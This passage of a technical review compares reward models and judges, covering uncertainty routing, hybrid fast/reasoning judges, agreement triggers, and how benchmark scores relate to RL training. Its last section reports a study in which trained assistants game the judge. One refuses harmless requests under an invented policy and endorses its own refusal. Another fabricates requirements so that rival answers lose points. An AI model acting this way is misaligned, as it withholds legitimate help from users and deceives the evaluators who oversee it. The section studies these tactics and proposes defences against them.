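Here $g$ is the raw preference, $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of the pair, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix $\Sigma$ makes $u$ close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. A higher $u$ weakens the preference. If $u$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1.35, the pair goes to the judge, DeepSeek-R1.

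On RM-Bench, lowering the threshold gave these results:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 69.6 | 64.9 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 71.6 |
| 26.7% | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 92.6 | 76.6 |
| 44.1% | 73.2 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 81.9 |
| 44.1%, chosen at random | 70.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 91.6 | 77.1 |
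| 100% | 76.8 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 88.1 |

With 44% of the judge calls, the system gets 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 45% for random routing. Nearly all of the improvement comes from mathematics and code. Routing can gain little in Safety because the two models are almost equally good there.

The uncertainty measure is worse at catching errors caused by style. At the 44% setting, the system gets 94% of the possible improvement on RM-Bench's Easy level but only 60% on the Hard level, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. A model that has learned to favour long answers can misjudge a familiar kind of pair while $u$ stays low.

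Time falls somewhat less than the number of judge calls, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on the pairs that are unfamiliar to the fast model. On RM-Bench, the run that sent 44% of pairs to the judge took 3,007 seconds, 47% less than the 5,642 seconds needed to judge them all.

The fast model was trained on fewer than 7,000 preference pairs and started at 68.0%, while Skywork's best scalar model scored 92.8%. The fast model had so much room to improve that almost any strong judge would have helped. A developer with a better scalar model should expect smaller gains.

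### One model with two speeds

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts both steps into a single Qwen3 model. The model reads the two answers and outputs its verdict, A or B, as the first token. If that verdict looks uncertain, the system appends the word "tie", which makes the model reason at length and decide again.

The system uses two measures of confidence. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B. If A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.20, the difference is 0.55, below the 8-billion-parameter model's threshold of 0.642. The other is the total probability of words other than A and B. A high total suggests that the model isn't ready to answer.

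Wu and colleagues write that reasoning starts only when both measures are low, but their results fit a rule in which one low measure is enough. On RewardBench, using both measures saves 39% of the tokens, while one measure alone saves 58% and the other 43%. A rule that required two low values would start reasoning less often than either measure alone, and so would save more tokens than either. Anyone rebuilding the system would need to check which rule the code uses.

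The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy when it always answers at once, when it always reasons, and when the confidence rule decides.

| Category | Always fast | Always reasoning | Hybrid | Tokens saved by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 32.1% |
| RM-Bench Math | 75.7 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 13.7% |
| RM-Bench Code | 64.9 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 21.4% |
| RM-Bench Safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 54.2% |
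| JudgeBench Knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 1.7% |
| JudgeBench Reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 3.9% |
| JudgeBench Math | 78.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 11.1% |
| JudgeBench Coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 22.5% |

The first two columns are also a matched comparison, since they use the same weights and differ only in reasoning. Reasoning adds 14 points in RM-Bench Math, 11 in Code and 19 on JudgeBench's logic puzzles, but about 1 in Chat and Safety and nothing in Knowledge. These results strongly support the claim about checkable answers. The RewardBench results fit it less well, since reasoning adds 6.3 points in Chat and 5.7 in Reasoning.

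The hybrid saves the most in Safety, where reasoning adds little, and less in mathematics, where it adds a lot. It thus learns much of what a category router would do, without anyone sorting the prompts. The exception is Knowledge, where the model reasons on 97% of the items and gains about nothing. Low confidence can show that a fast verdict is unreliable, but reasoning won't necessarily improve it, in this case presumably because the model lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply.

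Reasoning can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. On JudgeBench it corrects 25.7% of the fast verdicts and makes 18.1% wrong. Wu and colleagues calculate that always picking the right mode would give 90.3% accuracy, and they conclude that better routing could add a great deal. But two verdicts as accurate as the fast and reasoned ones, with unrelated errors, would give almost the same figure, because with only two options one of the verdicts is often right by chance, which no router can predict.

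Across the three benchmarks, reasoning would have corrected 1,523 of the fast verdicts that were wrong, and the router sent 95.8% of these to reasoning. However, it sent 61% of all items there, so the time savings were modest. The average time per item fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, while a fast verdict alone takes 0.12 seconds.

The hybrid therefore takes less compute than a purely generative judge, but it doesn't replace a scalar model where speed matters. Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3-8B generates no text and averages 83.2 on the same three benchmarks, only 1.1 points behind the hybrid. Most of the hybrid's advantage comes from RM-Bench, where it leads by 5.3 points.

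*CAMEL* (2026) describes a similar system that gives a first verdict, then writes a reflection and a final verdict only if the probabilities of the two options are too close.

### Agreement as a sign of an easy question

Instead of using probabilities, E-GRM, the system by Xue and colleagues, measures agreement among five quick answers. At least four must match to meet its 80% threshold. If fewer do, it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model chooses the best.

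Checking whether repeated answers agree works best when many different answers are possible. Five attempts at a competition problem rarely reach the same wrong number by accident. But when the task is to choose between A and B, a judge guessing at random five times would give at least four matching verdicts 37.5% of the time. A judge with a mistaken safety policy might also give the same wrong verdict all five times, and the system would then accept it without further reasoning.

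The trigger saves less time and computation than the paper's text suggests. Xue and colleagues report 62% less waiting time and 49% less computation on MATH, a set of competition problems. But in their comparison with and without the trigger, waiting time falls from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and computation from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations, which are reductions of 35% and 33%. The 49% is the increase from the lower computation figure to the higher one. Accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 78.4% with the trigger, which skips the long reasoning.

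On RM-Bench, the largest E-GRM judge scores 75.6% in Chat, 80.0% in Math, 66.5% in Code and 94.2% in Safety. At all three model sizes, E-GRM's score in each category is within 0.3 points of that of the RM-R1 judge built on a Qwen model of the same size. Separately trained judges usually differ by more than that, so the scores are weak evidence about how selective reasoning affects accuracy. Xue and colleagues do not break down the savings by category.

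### From benchmark scores to better answers

A higher benchmark score is useful only if it leads to better answers. The evidence for this is good for best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 averages and best-of-N results, which means the averages account for about three-quarters of the variation in those results. But the models range from poor to excellent, and the correlation would probably be weaker among a few top models with similar scores.

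Benchmark scores are much less closely related to the assistant's performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant with each of 17 scalar models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Before training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants that performed about equally well, close to the 60.3 averaged by a version trained with DPO.

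PPO worked better when the reward model and the assistant came from the same model family. The assistant was an early version of Tulu 3. Reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often scored higher on the benchmark but trained the assistant much less well, even though Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also lowered the results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the finished one.

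None of the 17 runs included a generative judge, so it is unclear whether a judge's model family also matters. A developer can reasonably use a leaderboard to pick Skywork's model for choosing among finished answers, but the same leaderboard is a poor guide when the model will be used to train an assistant from a different family.

Xu and colleagues also tested their combined system in reinforcement learning. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, giving six pairs, and each answer's reward was its average advantage over the other three. A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 could replace the fast model's number for a pair. Without the judge, the trained assistant won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard. It won 29.8% when the system sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random. These differences are small for a test of 500 prompts and single training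 runs, and small for the more than 21,000 judge calls they took. Sending pairs to the judge had a much larger effect on the reward model's benchmark accuracy than on the assistant's win rate.

### When the assistant learns to fool the judge

During reinforcement learning, the assistant keeps changing and may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. A fixed benchmark contains few such answers. Liu and colleagues examined how the two kinds of supervision perform during such training, using general prompts without an answer key.

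They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, treating its ratings from 0 to 9 as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those ratings, trained assistants against the smaller judges, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results. Some of the small judges reasoned before rating, and others gave only a rating. The rating-only judges are not Bradley-Terry models, but like scalar models, they write no assessment, and their reward is a probability-weighted average rating.

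The middle column shows agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance).

| Small judge | Agreement | Assistant's rating from gpt-oss-120b after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rating only | 87.8 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, rating only, with rubrics | 89.7 | rises, then collapses |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | rises, then collapses |
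| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then reinforcement | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then reinforcement | 89.3 | high |

Agreement on the test set does not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had almost the lowest agreement and succeeded. Larger rating-only judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. Judges that had learned to reason for about 40 or 200 tokens gave worse results than the one that reasoned for nearly 1,000.

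When Liu and colleagues read the highly rated assistant's answers, they found that it had stopped helping its users, which undermines the experiment's apparent win for reasoning judges. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then announced the end of its response, added a note that the refusal was correct, and invented a policy banning exactly this kind of request. The gold-standard judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer a 9. The assistant used the same strategy in all 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected.

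The reasoning judges reproduced the larger judge's reasoning so closely that they shared its weakness. Ratings improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps, then rose sharply once the assistant found that weakness. The rating-only judges failed earlier, in ways that gpt-oss-120b could detect, but neither kind of training produced an assistant that would satisfy someone who wanted an essay.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, this 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models listed. Another assistant, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. It added made-up requirements to the user's request and then met them, which led GPT-4.1 to mark down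 the other answer for ignoring them. The trick doesn't always transfer, since two of the three assistants trained with the single-answer judges scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

Liu and colleagues had already written a rule against manipulation into the judge's prompt. They then added warnings about this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it. They suggest training judges on such attacks, changing the prompts and rubrics during training, and combining several judges.

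The example also suggests some less expensive precautions. A program can count refusals, and a sudden rise on harmless prompts would have exposed this assistant immediately. The program can also remove any statements about an answer's own quality before the judge sees the answer. A person should read a sample of answers whenever the reward jumps. Developers who train with a reasoning judge could also score a sample with a scalar model trained on unrelated preferences, at almost no extra expense. Liu and colleagues did not test that combination, but a scalar model trained on pairs that penalise needless refusals might well rate these answers low.
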